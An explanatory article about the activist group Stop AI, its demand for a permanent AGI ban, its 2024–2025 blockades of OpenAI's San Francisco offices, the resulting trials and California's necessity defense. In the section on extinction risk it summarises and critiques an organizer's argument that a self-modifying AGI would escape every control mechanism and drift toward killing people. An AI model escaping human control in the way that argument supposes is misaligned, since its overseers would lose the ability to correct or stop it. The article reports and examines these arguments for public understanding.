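# Stop AI's blockades, arrests and trials over OpenAI's San Francisco offices

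## Stop AI and its demand for a permanent ban

Stop AI is a small activist group in Oakland, California, that wants governments to permanently ban the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. The group's members believe AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of those tasks, and that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

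Since October 2024, Stop AI members have protested by sitting in front of the doors of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and once by chaining them shut. Police arrested several of them, and prosecutors brought misdemeanor charges. The defendants admitted what they had done but wanted a trial so that a jury would hear about the risk of extinction from AI. Most organizations that worry about AI avoid this kind of civil disobedience, which means openly breaking a law, without violence, for a political or moral end.

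### The people

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024. Both had belonged to PauseAI, an international group that asks for a temporary pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI's American organization, told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out." The two men wanted to break the law in protest, which PauseAI forbids. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Stop AI grew out of an informal "No AGI" hashtag on social media. In a July 2025 press release, Stop AI (2025) listed a third co-founder, Derek Allen, who rarely appears in press coverage.

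The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported that Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student, moved from Seattle to set up the group. The group expelled him in November 2025, when he was 27, after he allegedly assaulted a colleague, and he then disappeared.

Reichstadter, in his mid-forties, left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign. Before that, he had gone on a two-week hunger strike over climate change in 2022 and later spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's decision overturning Roe v. Wade. He told Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, that he first thought about the dangers of very powerful AI in college and that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made the fear concrete. In September 2025 he began a 30-day hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic, another leading AI company.

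Wynd Kaufmyn taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. She was 69 when she went to jail in 2026, according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. She met Kirchner and Reichstadter at a demonstration in support of Palestine and started going to their meetings. Some of her reasons concern AI and others predate it. She told Morgan the trouble comes from having "corporations running the world."

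Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, joined Stop AI in June 2025 after a priest advised him to find a community. He had quit his job and was living on the street, trying to drop out of a system he thought bankrupt, and had seen the group's red flyers around the Bay Area. He moved into a house with its three core members, none of whom had a day job, as he recounted in KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026). The members chose him as their leader in fall 2025.

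The house was in West Oakland, and in December 2025 KQED described Stop AI as mostly a small group of people who had once lived there together. The group's numbers have stayed low. About 20 people were in the crowd when Kaufmyn announced her sentence outside San Francisco City Hall in 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. By April 2026 five people shared the leadership.

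Stop AI's membership is loose enough that reporters disagree about who belongs. In April 2026, the group said it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. Morgan wrote that Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes. But during Kaufmyn's trial, Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* still described Reichstadter as affiliated with the group.

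### What the group wants banned

Stop AI states its demand most fully in an undated proposal that asks governments to "permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI," which it also calls AGI. Under the proposal, governments would also force companies to stop all work on general-purpose models and destroy existing ones. The proposal defines general-purpose models as those at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a definition that covers every leading chatbot now in use.

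The group also wants to limit the computing power used to train AI models, which developers measure in floating point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic. Governments would start by destroying any neural network whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Because better algorithms get more out of each operation, Stop AI wants the limit to fall eventually to 10<sup>12</sup> FLOPs, ten trillion times lower.

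That lower number looks like a mistake. The group justifies it by comparison with Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and ran at 80 teraFLOPs. But Watson's figure measures operations per second, while the cap limits the total operations used in training. At that speed, Watson would have used up the allowance in about an eightieth of a second. Taken literally, the cap would outlaw nearly every useful neural network, including many that sort mail or read medical scans. Stop AI foresees some of this and wants a phase-out to avoid the collapse of infrastructure, though it adds that such a collapse would be better than extinction.

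Other items on the list have little to do with superintelligence. Governments would ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, let the members of a profession vote to keep AI tools out of their work, and track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons. A new US agency would protect the public from AI, and its staff would have to already believe that nobody can ever control a superintelligence. When asked whether it wants to ban all AI, the group answers, "Not necessarily, just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive."

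In public, members use shorter versions of the demand, which differ. In May 2025, Kirchner told Campbell (2025), in *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence*, that the primary demand was to ban both AGI and superintelligence. An announcement from that July, reproduced in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, called on the US government in particular to shut down OpenAI and any other company building AGI, and to ban AGI development. In a November interview with Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, Hall mentioned only a "permanent global ban on the development of artificial super intelligence." Gazetteer SF's account of the 2026 sentencing describes the demand as an international ban on "the development of AI," without qualifiers.

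A ban on superintelligence alone would leave today's products on the market, and might leave AGI there too, while a ban on AGI might already cover some of those products. On the day OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

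Stop AI has consistently demanded a permanent ban. It names no test that a developer could pass to have the ban lifted, which separates it from many prominent people who share its fears. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell all backed a public call to prohibit superintelligence, but Russell described it as a "proposal to require adequate safety measures" rather than a ban in the usual sense, as quoted in The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

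OpenAI has said that its goal is to develop AGI that "benefits all of humanity." It has defined AGI both as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Stop AI replies that even a cure for cancer or a fix for the climate would not be worth having from a machine that might later become lethal.

### From extinction risk to blocked doors

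Kirchner told KQED that nobody can show that a machine "smarter than us will stay safe forever," and he pointed to the many less intelligent species that humans have driven to extinction. Because human extinction would be irreversible, Stop AI places the burden of proof on the companies. It argues that they cannot meet that burden and so should not build such a machine.

One of the group's organizers set out a longer version of the argument in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024). He argued that no one can show in advance that AGI is safe, because there is no AGI to experiment on and no mathematical model could capture how a machine that modifies itself will affect the whole world around it over time. He also argued that an AGI's code and hardware would evolve, as parts were copied with variations and the variants better at getting themselves maintained and reproduced spread. Because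 machines need conditions that kill people, such as extreme temperatures and harsh chemicals, he argued that the system would, over a long enough period, drift toward creating those conditions whatever goals its designers gave it, and that no control mechanism could prevent every such effect. He put the eventual risk of extinction above 99%.

Hardly anyone claims to have a proof that a superintelligence would stay safe forever. But nobody has such a proof for other powerful technologies either, and the lack of one does not make disaster likely. When a colleague's press release went straight from "no proof" to "greater than 99%," the organizer called it a "reasoning leap." A reader replied under his post that only a fringe minority, even among people worried about AI, believe that figure. Some researchers also think safety is achievable. Bengio wants new systems to be "fundamentally incapable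 of harming people," which suggests he thinks this is possible.

Estimates of the danger differ enormously:

| Who | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 99.5% |
| Nate Soares, his co-author | above 95% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% to 20% |
| 2,778 published AI researchers, as Stop AI cites them | 19% |

The first two figures come from the magazine Arc, and Hinton's from a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026). Stop AI's press release cites an earlier interview in which Hinton put the odds of human survival at about fifty-fifty. The survey figure is also uncertain. In October 2024 the group was citing 14% from a survey by the same research organization, and the organizer doubted that such polls reveal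 whether respondents had thought the matter through. Some critics reject such estimates altogether, including the writer Cory Doctorow, who, interviewed by Salon (2026), treats talk of AI becoming smarter than people as a distraction from what is mostly a labor issue.

Even so, 10% would be an extraordinary risk to take with everyone's lives, and Stop AI argues next that the companies know it. This is the best documented part of its case. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement in 2023 acknowledging a risk of extinction from AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us." The group weakens its evidence by also citing Altman's line that AI will probably lead to the end of the world but produce great companies in the meantime. The press release presents this as a plain admission, but the organizer called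 it Altman's "signature joke" in his post.

In November 2025 Kaufmyn spoke of "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years." Stop AI's proposal relies on forecasts from Altman, Elon Musk and the DeepMind scientist Shane Legg. The group also argues that little is lost by acting early if AGI turns out to be five years further off than it feared, whereas if AGI is a year away and nobody acts, there may be no second chance. It places the point of no return at the moment AI can do AI research better than the best human experts, because AI could then repeatedly improve its own design and pass quickly from AGI to superintelligence.

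In October 2024, the group's own organizer disagreed about the dates and thought "AGI in a year" made no sense. Later events have given short forecasts more support, at least for AGI. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that AGI could be as little as three years away, and Brockman made his remark about Astra weeks later. For superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports that leading experts believe it is less than ten years away. None of this establishes Kaufmyn's estimate of one to three years, which requires AGI to arrive, become superintelligence almost at once, and then escape control. The experts who accept the first step are divided on the other two.

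Most of Stop AI's allies disagree with the last step of its argument, that a short deadline justifies blockades. The group argues that companies release new systems faster than officials can understand them, and that the government ignores a public that already wants AI restrained. It cites a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. It plans to use peaceful civil disobedience to draw 3.5% of the population, about 12 million people in the United States, into active protest. It takes this threshold from research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth on movements that overthrew governments. Stop AI also claims in its proposal that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centers, and that the resulting criminal records do not matter "if we're all dead."

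The campaigns Chenoweth studied sought to bring down regimes, not to ban a technology, and telling a pollster that one favors regulation takes far less commitment than blocking a doorway. The organizer conceded the second point in 2024, when he wrote that he expected most Americans did not feel strongly yet. He saw the blockades mainly as a way to trouble OpenAI and get attention, and thought other communities would do most of the work of restricting AI.

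Politicians have also taken up the issue through conventional politics since the group wrote its proposal. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has enlisted members of Parliament to press it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which is nearly the demand as Hall phrased it. The legislation is still far from becoming law, and someone who expects extinction within three years could fairly call that pace too slow.

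Stop AI has changed its approach. Hall thought that frightening people made them shut down, and under him the group began to talk more about jobs, surveillance and autonomous weapons alongside extinction. By her sentencing, Kaufmyn was turning her attention from the companies to the city's legislators. "They're the ones that need to stop those companies," she told Gazetteer SF.

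## The OpenAI blockades of 2024 and February 2025

Stop AI members blocked access to OpenAI's San Francisco offices four times in a little over five months. The group listed the first three blockades in a public notice about an upcoming trial. Reporters watched the fourth, when members chained the front doors of the company's headquarters.

| Date | Place | Method | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, September 12, 2024 | 1515 Third Street | Blocked the road outside | Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter charged |
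| Tuesday, September 24, 2024 | 575 Florida Street | Blocked the entrance | Kirchner and Reichstadter charged |
| Monday, October 21, 2024 | 575 Florida Street | Blocked the entrance, in a sit-in planned for noon | Kirchner and Reichstadter charged |
| Saturday, February 22, 2025 | 1455 Third Street | Chained and padlocked the front doors, then sat in front of them | Five at the doors, about 35 in the crowd, three arrested |

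### The three actions of 2024

Little is known about the first three blockades. The trial notice gives dates and addresses but not how many people took part, how long they stayed or what the police did. The dates are also slightly uncertain, because Reichstadter later told KQED that the group had blocked OpenAI's doors "from October to February," which leaves out the September 24 action.

*Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* gave the place and time of the blockade planned for October 21 a week in advance, and said the group would refuse to work with anyone who did not intend to be peaceful. It predicted arrests and named Kirchner and Reichstadter as the two willing to be arrested repeatedly. The later charges suggest that both took part. The blockade may have been very small, since two people are enough to sit in front of a gate.

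All three actions fell on weekdays, when they had some chance of obstructing OpenAI's staff. Noon was an odd time to start, though, since most people coming to the office that day would already have been inside.

The defendants admitted to KQED that they had prevented business operations at OpenAI, which is what prosecutors alleged. But they had reasons to want the blockades to look effective, and they gave no figure for the hours or work lost. OpenAI did not respond to KQED's questions.

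Kirchner and Reichstadter were due in court on January 6, 2025, though Stop AI expected a delay. On January 10, the group held a lawful protest on Third Street. It had promised in the invitation not to block any road or entrance, writing, "We just plan to hold signs."

### The chained doors on February 22, 2025

Stop AI invited people to its next protest at the same address on a Saturday, between 2:00 and 4:00 p.m. The group again called it a "legal protest," but this time the invitation did not promise to leave the entrances alone. It also did not mention a sit-in, although Stop AI had said before the protest that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of the doors, according to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The group seems to have planned a lawful rally for most of the crowd and an illegal sit-in for a few volunteers.

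About 35 people came, according to *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*, an article in Golden Gate Xpress, San Francisco State University's student newspaper. "We're gonna lock the doors now to this company," Kirchner said through a bullhorn, inviting anyone who agreed to join in. Reichstadter told the crowd that they had a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to their lives. KQED reported that he then put a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it. He and several others sat down in front of the door.

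The police arrived after OpenAI called 911 and asked them to remove the protesters. *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, a 2026 press release from the San Francisco District Attorney, gives the prosecution's version of what followed, based on testimony and evidence from Wynd Kaufmyn's trial. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but the protesters refused. *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr*, a news report reposted by OccupySF, also describes this refusal.

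The offer would have let the protesters keep their signs, speeches and audience, but they would have had to give up the blockade, and therefore the arrests that some of them wanted.

Police captain Sean Perdomo said officers warned the protesters that they could face misdemeanor trespassing charges, which he said could bring up to six months in jail or a $1,000 fine. The officers then began arresting them one at a time. As they walked Derek Allen to a police van, he called out that AI would destroy humanity within a few years and that other people could do "exactly what I'm doing right now." After three arrests, officers cut the lock and chains with bolt cutters. Golden Gate Xpress counted five protesters at the entrance but did not report what happened to the other two.

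None of these accounts gives the length of the blockade. The District Attorney's office wrote that officers "cited" the protesters, while reporters wrote that officers arrested or detained them. Both can be true, because California police often release people arrested for misdemeanors with a citation, a written notice to appear in court.

The three people arrested were probably Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and Allen. KQED reported that police detained the first two, and Golden Gate Xpress described Allen's arrest. A different group of three, Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and Kirchner, was awaiting trial together in late 2025.

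That overlap may explain why KALW (2025), the San Francisco public radio station, gave a different version of events. It reported that three members had chained themselves to OpenAI's doors in 2024 to keep employees from getting to work. Reporters who covered the February protest described a chain on the doors, not on the protesters, and by Stop AI's account, its 2024 actions involved no chains. KALW probably combined several actions into one.

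### Whether the blockade endangered anyone

After the jury convicted Kaufmyn in 2026, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end." Her office's account of the day mentions no injuries, threats or people trapped inside. KQED reported that OpenAI's offices were closed because it was a Saturday.

The chain is the best evidence for Jenkins's view. A building's occupants may need its front doors in a fire, and a closed office can still have guards, cleaners or a few employees inside. The protesters could hardly have been sure the office was empty. But the building presumably had other exits, and officers removed the chain that same afternoon. Jenkins did not argue in the District Attorney's press release that the chain created a fire hazard, or identify any other specific danger. From what her office described,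 the blockade was a clear trespass that posed a small, avoidable risk, and her phrase makes it sound worse.

### The protest over Suchir Balaji's death

The February protest was also about Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher. In October 2024, The New York Times reported his claim that the company had broken copyright law in training its models. He was found dead in his San Francisco apartment the next month. The medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. His parents dispute that finding and, according to Fox LA, sued the city and county. OpenAI expressed condolences and said it had offered to help the police.

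In the invitation, Stop AI put "Justice For Suchir!" ahead of "Close OpenAI!" It demanded a full FBI investigation, federal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and the permanent ban on AGI. The group stated as fact that Balaji "was recently killed," but a few lines later it cited a private investigator hired by his parents who said only that he might have been. Kirchner was more careful at the protest, saying the group was not claiming that AI had killed Balaji, only that foul play was possible and that someone should investigate.

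Balaji's mother, Poornima Ramarao, told the student newspaper that the police had not checked every entrance to her son's building. She also rejected the idea that unemployment had put him under stress, saying he had many job offers. Protesters chanted, "When whistleblowers die, resistance is justified," as they locked the doors.

His death probably drew more people to the February protest. Stop AI's event page lists 75 attendees for it, compared with 18 for the one in January. These are most likely sign-ups, since the reporter counted about half as many people in February, but the two figures are roughly comparable because they come from the same website. The weekend date and the prospect of arrests may also have increased attendance.

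Stop AI's focus on Balaji's death also took attention away from its call for a ban on AGI. Most of the student newspaper's article was about how Balaji died, and its reader comments were about him rather than the ban. His death had no direct bearing on whether AGI would cause human extinction. By calling it a killing, Stop AI added an unproven accusation to a case that was already a lot for the public to accept.

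### What a blockade could stop

After someone from the San Francisco public defender's office served Sam Altman with a subpoena in November 2025, Stop AI wrote that all its actions had been "an attempt to slow OpenAI down," as quoted by OccupySF. The February 2025 blockade could hardly have slowed the company, because the offices were closed and the police cut the chain. The headquarters may not have been in full use yet, since Mayor Daniel Lurie spoke 16 days later at the opening of OpenAI's new headquarters in the same neighborhood, Mission Bay.

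A weekday blockade could have done somewhat more by delaying employees and visitors, forcing them to find another door, and taking up managers' and guards' time. But software engineers can work from home, and OpenAI trains its models in data centers far from San Francisco, which keep running when the office is blocked. To delay a training run by blocking doors, protesters would have to keep essential staff out of a data center for a long time, which a handful of people who expect to be arrested within hours cannot do.

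OpenAI's releases show no obvious delay either. In December 2024, between the third and fourth blockades, the company announced its o3 model, which Stop AI later described as "potentially AGI." The blockades may have delayed OpenAI's work by a few hours, but that would have been too little to affect anything the group cared about.

The organizer's more modest goal was to trouble OpenAI and get attention. The February action met it better than the earlier ones because it brought reporters to the scene and gave them a chain, speeches and arrests to describe. Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world." Whatever attention they got did not produce a larger movement in San Francisco. When Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026, about 20 members came to a press conference on the steps of City Hall, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that attended.

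### Arrest, release and return

In his October 2024 post, the organizer described the blockades as a cycle. The group would announce a sit-in, let the police arrest its members, and return to the same gate after their release, until a judge held them "on remand," meaning in jail until trial. At trial they would argue that they had acted out of necessity. If a jury agreed, he thought, they could then block AI offices and data centers to their "heart's content." He was too hopeful, because one acquittal would not oblige police, prosecutors or another jury to accept the next blockade.

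Each part of the cycle depends on the others. A public announcement brings supporters and reporters, but also gives the company time to plan around the blockade. The arrest turns a brief obstruction into news and starts a court case. Protesters can return once they are released, which is likely as long as the charges are minor and nobody is hurt. This is one practical reason for a group like Stop AI to stay nonviolent, apart from any moral one.

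The group moved more slowly than the organizer had promised. The second blockade came twelve days after the first, the third about four weeks later, and the fourth four months after that. Reichstadter locked the doors at the fourth, although he and Kirchner were already facing charges.

After February 2025, Stop AI kept returning to Third Street but advertised lawful protests. One was on a Friday in July from 4:30 to 6:30 p.m., when employees leaving work might see the signs. By November, KALW was describing a monthly protest.

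Courts can also discourage repeat protests by raising the penalty for returning. A judge ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI's premises, so he could be jailed just for going back, as he was in December 2025.

Prosecutors charged Kirchner and Reichstadter with trespassing and other offenses over the protests. For the February blockade, they charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanors:

- interfering with a business
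- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business
- unlawful assembly
- refusing to disperse at a riot

Neither the reporters nor the District Attorney's office described any violence by the protesters, despite the name of the last charge. The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts, but the judge later dismissed the first, her lawyer told Gazetteer SF.

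## The necessity defense and extinction risk in California law

Stop AI's members admitted blocking OpenAI's doors, so they needed a legal excuse. They chose necessity, the claim that a defendant broke the law to prevent a greater harm and had no adequate legal alternative. California appeals courts have allowed a prisoner who said she escaped to avoid a sexual attack, and a homeless man who slept in a park, to raise this defense. In the earlier case closest to Stop AI's, they refused it to people who trespassed at a missile maker to prevent nuclear war.

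### What prosecutors must prove

A jury considers necessity only after the prosecution has proved the crime, as a California appeals court explained in *People v. Waters* (1985). Prosecutors charged Wynd Kaufmyn with four misdemeanors over the doors chained in February 2025 and had to prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt.

| Offense (Penal Code section) | What the prosecution must prove | Specific intent? | Maximum penalty |
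|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a business, 602.1(a) | The defendant intentionally interfered with a business open to the public by obstructing or intimidating staff or customers, and refused a request to leave | Arguable | 90 days in jail, a $400 fine, or both |
| Trespass with intent to interfere with a business, 602(k) | The defendant entered the property in order to damage it or to obstruct the owner's lawful business | Yes | Six months, $1,000, or both |
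| Unlawful assembly, 407 | The defendant willfully joined two or more people who met to commit a crime, or to do something lawful in a violent way, and knew the gathering was unlawful | No | Six months, $1,000, or both |
| Refusing to disperse, 409 | The defendant was at a riot, rout or unlawful assembly, an officer lawfully ordered people to leave, and the defendant willfully stayed | No | Six months, $1,000, or both |

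Trespass under section 602(k) requires specific intent, which is a purpose beyond the act itself. The California Court of Appeal confirmed this in *People v. Hsiung* (2026), which concerned Wayne Hsiung, an animal rights activist who entered poultry farms. Under the same rule, a prosecutor would have to show that Stop AI's members went onto OpenAI's property to obstruct its business, not merely that they sat there.

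To convict someone of unlawful assembly, the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew the gathering was unlawful, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2685. Participating in an Unlawful Assembly* (2006). But it need not prove a specific intent to do anything unlawful or violent, according to a 1927 ruling cited in the instruction's notes, which appear in FlawFinder's *CALCRIM (Jury Instructions) § 2685*.

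The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2686. Refusal to Disperse* (2025) lists only presence, a lawful order and a willful decision to stay as elements of refusing to disperse. Staying with the specific intent to commit violent or unlawful acts is a separate California offense under section 416(a), according to the Judicial Council's *CALCRIM No. 2687. Refusal to Disperse*. Acting "willfully" means acting on purpose and does not require an intent to break the law, as the San Diego Superior Court's *People v. Weber* (1984) explains.

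The interference charge is harder to classify. California's Penal Code section 602.1 applies to anyone who "intentionally interferes" with a business, and that phrase could refer to the obstruction itself or to a further purpose behind it. The business must also be "open to the public," and a corporate headquarters that was closed for the weekend may not qualify.

Refusing to disperse carries a maximum of six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, according to Shouse Law, a California criminal defense firm. The trespass and unlawful assembly charges carry the same maximum, which is the state's default penalty for misdemeanors.

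Much of the proof came from the protesters' own actions. They showed that they meant to obstruct the company by chaining the doors, and they refused a request to leave when, according to the San Francisco District Attorney, they would not move to the sidewalk. Prosecutors did not have to prove violence, because a group that meets to commit a crime is an unlawful assembly even if it is peaceful.

### The six conditions and the judge's power

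No California statute creates the necessity defense. Judges developed it case by case, and in 1985 one of them, Justice Scott of the Court of Appeal, complained of "a state of confusion" and asked the legislature to settle the matter. Judges now rely on a standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). Under it, a defendant must prove all of the following:

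1. There was an emergency, and she acted to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or another person.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. She did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She actually believed, when she acted, that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in her circumstances would have believed the same.
6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

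The defendant must prove all six conditions by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that each is more likely true than not. This standard is much lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Stop AI's members can easily prove the last condition, since they did not build the technology they fear.

The defendants may never get the chance to prove the other conditions for necessity. Before a jury hears about necessity, the defense usually gives the judge an offer of proof, a summary of the evidence it would present. The judge decides whether a reasonable jury that believed all of that evidence could find necessity, not whether the evidence is true. If evidence for even one condition is missing, the judge may refuse to instruct the jury on the defense. In Hsiung's case, the trial judge also barred testimony about necessity. Stop AI wanted a jury to hear about human extinction,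 so a similar ruling would take away both its necessity defense and much of its reason for having a trial.

### A planned emergency

Human extinction would certainly be a significant harm. The harder task is to show an emergency.

Stop AI's best argument is that a danger becomes an emergency when people must act to prevent it, even if the harm would come later. If a dam will burst in a month and the repairs take a month, it is already an emergency. The group makes the same argument about AI that can improve its own design.

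California's necessity defense leaves some room for dangers that are not instant. In its notes on necessity, the Judicial Council of California distinguishes the defense from duress, in which the danger is so immediate that the defendant has no time to form a criminal intent. A defendant who claims necessity faces harm "in the immediate future" and has time to compare her options. Lasting hardship can also qualify. In the 1998 case *In re Eichorn*, a homeless man who slept in a park won the right to argue necessity although his lack of money and shelter was not sudden.

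Even so, Kaufmyn's one to three years is far from the immediate future. In *Weber*, the San Diego Superior Court refused the defense to anti-nuclear protesters who had trespassed or blocked a street or sidewalk at the arms maker General Dynamics and a Navy submarine base. The judges wrote that necessity is "not a cause or a potentiality." They considered the argument that nuclear war was a question of survival. They answered that so are food and shelter for people who lack them, yet the law does not let hungry people loot markets.

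The California Court of Appeal raised a further obstacle in *Hsiung*, holding that Hsiung's long preparation undermined his claim to have acted in an emergency. The court used a dictionary definition of an emergency as something "unforeseen." Before he and several hundred other activists went to an egg farm in 2018, Hsiung had gathered video of sick hens, consulted a veterinarian and obtained a law professor's written opinion that a rescue would be legal.

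Stop AI had publicly announced its October 2024 and February 2025 sit-ins beforehand. After *Hsiung*, a judge could reject the necessity defense on the basis of that advance notice alone, without hearing any evidence about AI.

The reasoning in *Hsiung* is open to criticism because planning proves only that a defendant had time to think, not that the danger could wait. Christopher Berry, a lawyer for an animal rights group, similarly told Roemer (2026), in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*, that ongoing cruelty is still an emergency if every lawful remedy has failed. The ruling also works against careful defendants, because checking their facts and legal position makes their belief look more reasonable but their act look less like a response to an emergency.

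### OpenAI's lawful business

Prosecutors could also argue that the law cannot treat a legal business as an evil. They might cite *People v. Garziano* (1991), a California Court of Appeal case about three people who helped shut down a family planning clinic for the length of a demonstration. Each testified that the aim was to prevent abortions. The court ruled that necessity cannot excuse a crime meant to stop others from exercising their constitutional rights, and that a woman's decision to exercise such a right cannot be a "significant evil."

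*Garziano* applies poorly to Stop AI because the patients in that case had a constitutional right to what the protesters wanted to prevent, while OpenAI has no obvious constitutional right to build a superintelligence. OpenAI does have property rights, but if those were enough to defeat a necessity defense, the defense could never excuse a trespass.

A broader version of the argument is more dangerous for Stop AI. Courts look to the state's laws to decide what counts as an evil. In a 2001 case, a woman could not claim necessity for hoarding dozens of cats to save them from euthanasia, because California law allowed shelters to kill them. A prosecutor could argue that elected officials have likewise chosen to let companies develop AI.

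The defense would answer that permission to do research does not include permission to kill everyone, and that the public policy of preventing deaths is about as settled as any. This is a reasonable answer, but the judges in *Hsiung* accepted that animal cruelty was against public policy and still held that citizens were not entitled to enter a farm and stop it themselves.

### Lawful protest as an alternative

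Prosecutors can point to lawful protest as an alternative, since Stop AI had protested lawfully in January 2025 and the police offered that option again on the day protesters chained the doors.

The defendants answer that their legal alternatives were not "adequate" because signs on a sidewalk do not stop a company from building anything. In *People v. Lovercamp*, the 1974 case of the escaped prisoner, the court accepted that a legal alternative could be an illusion if there was no time to complain or if earlier complaints had been futile. Stop AI argues that governments move too slowly, and that a political campaign is not an alternative if extinction comes before it succeeds.

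Anti-nuclear protesters raised the necessity defense in *In re Weller* (1985), a California Court of Appeal case. They had entered the property of Lockheed, which made the Trident missile, to hand leaflets to its employees. They offered testimony from Robert Aldridge, a former Lockheed design leader, that Trident made nuclear war imminent, and they said they had already tried lawful leafleting and political campaigning. The court held that citizens of a free society, unlike prisoners, can never use up the political process or the right to protest, and that losing a political argument does not entitle anyone to break the law.

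Other courts have agreed, including the Colorado Supreme Court in *Andrews v. People* (1990). Protesters at the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant argued that years of lobbying and demonstrations had not worked, but the court said they had not shown that every other reasonable option would be futile.

The one real difference between Lockheed and OpenAI is that Lockheed was building a weapon for the government, and the judges in *Weller* stressed that voters control national defense policy. OpenAI's own managers decide what it builds. Opponents of AGI also lack a remedy that the judges in Hsiung's case thought he should have tried. Under California law, a citizen who swears that animal cruelty is taking place at a particular site can get a magistrate to order a search, but no similar procedure would send the police to inspect an AI company for extinction risk.

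However, Stop AI asks governments for a permanent ban, which only the political process can deliver, so the rule in *Weller* applies again. The rule is harsh because it treats any open political channel as adequate, however slow. It would apply even to a protester who was right about the danger and knew that politicians would act too late. The judges came close to acknowledging this when they wrote that people who break the law for a cause must accept the consequences and hope that historians will "look charitably upon them."

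Aldridge did not accept the rule. In a law article, Aldridge and Stark (1986) defended necessity as a basis for what they called "citizen intervention" against nuclear weapons and reported that defendants had sometimes won with it.

### Direct and indirect civil disobedience

In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further and ruled out the necessity defense for a whole category of protest. In December 1989, thirty people entered a federal tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood on the walls and obstructed the office's work. They objected to American involvement in El Salvador and said they were trying to prevent more killing there. The trial judge believed their motives were purely humanitarian but refused to consider necessity.

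In upholding that decision, the appeals judges separated direct from indirect civil disobedience. A protest is direct when people break the very law they object to, as Black Americans did when they sat at segregated lunch counters. It is also direct when people physically prevent a law from causing a particular harm. The judges imagined a city council that ordered a suspected carcinogen put into the drinking water, and said that blocking the delivery would be direct. A protest is indirect when people break some other law, such as a trespass law, to put pressure on the government. The tax office protest was indirect, and the judges held that necessity can never excuse that kind. They gave three reasons:

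- A validly enacted policy is not a harm that a court can recognize.
- The protest cannot prevent the harm by itself, because Congress must first change its mind.
- People can always lobby Congress instead.

Stop AI's members would say that they went to the company creating the danger and tried to stop its work, rather than protesting at an unrelated place such as a tax office. The ruling also fits their case imperfectly, since the judges were writing about government policy and OpenAI's research is not government policy.

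Stopping the imagined truck would keep its poison out of the water supply, but blocking OpenAI's front doors stops only people, and the training of its models continues elsewhere. A blockade could reduce the risk of extinction only by persuading OpenAI, other companies or a government to do something they would not otherwise have done, which makes it indirect in the way that mattered most to the judges.

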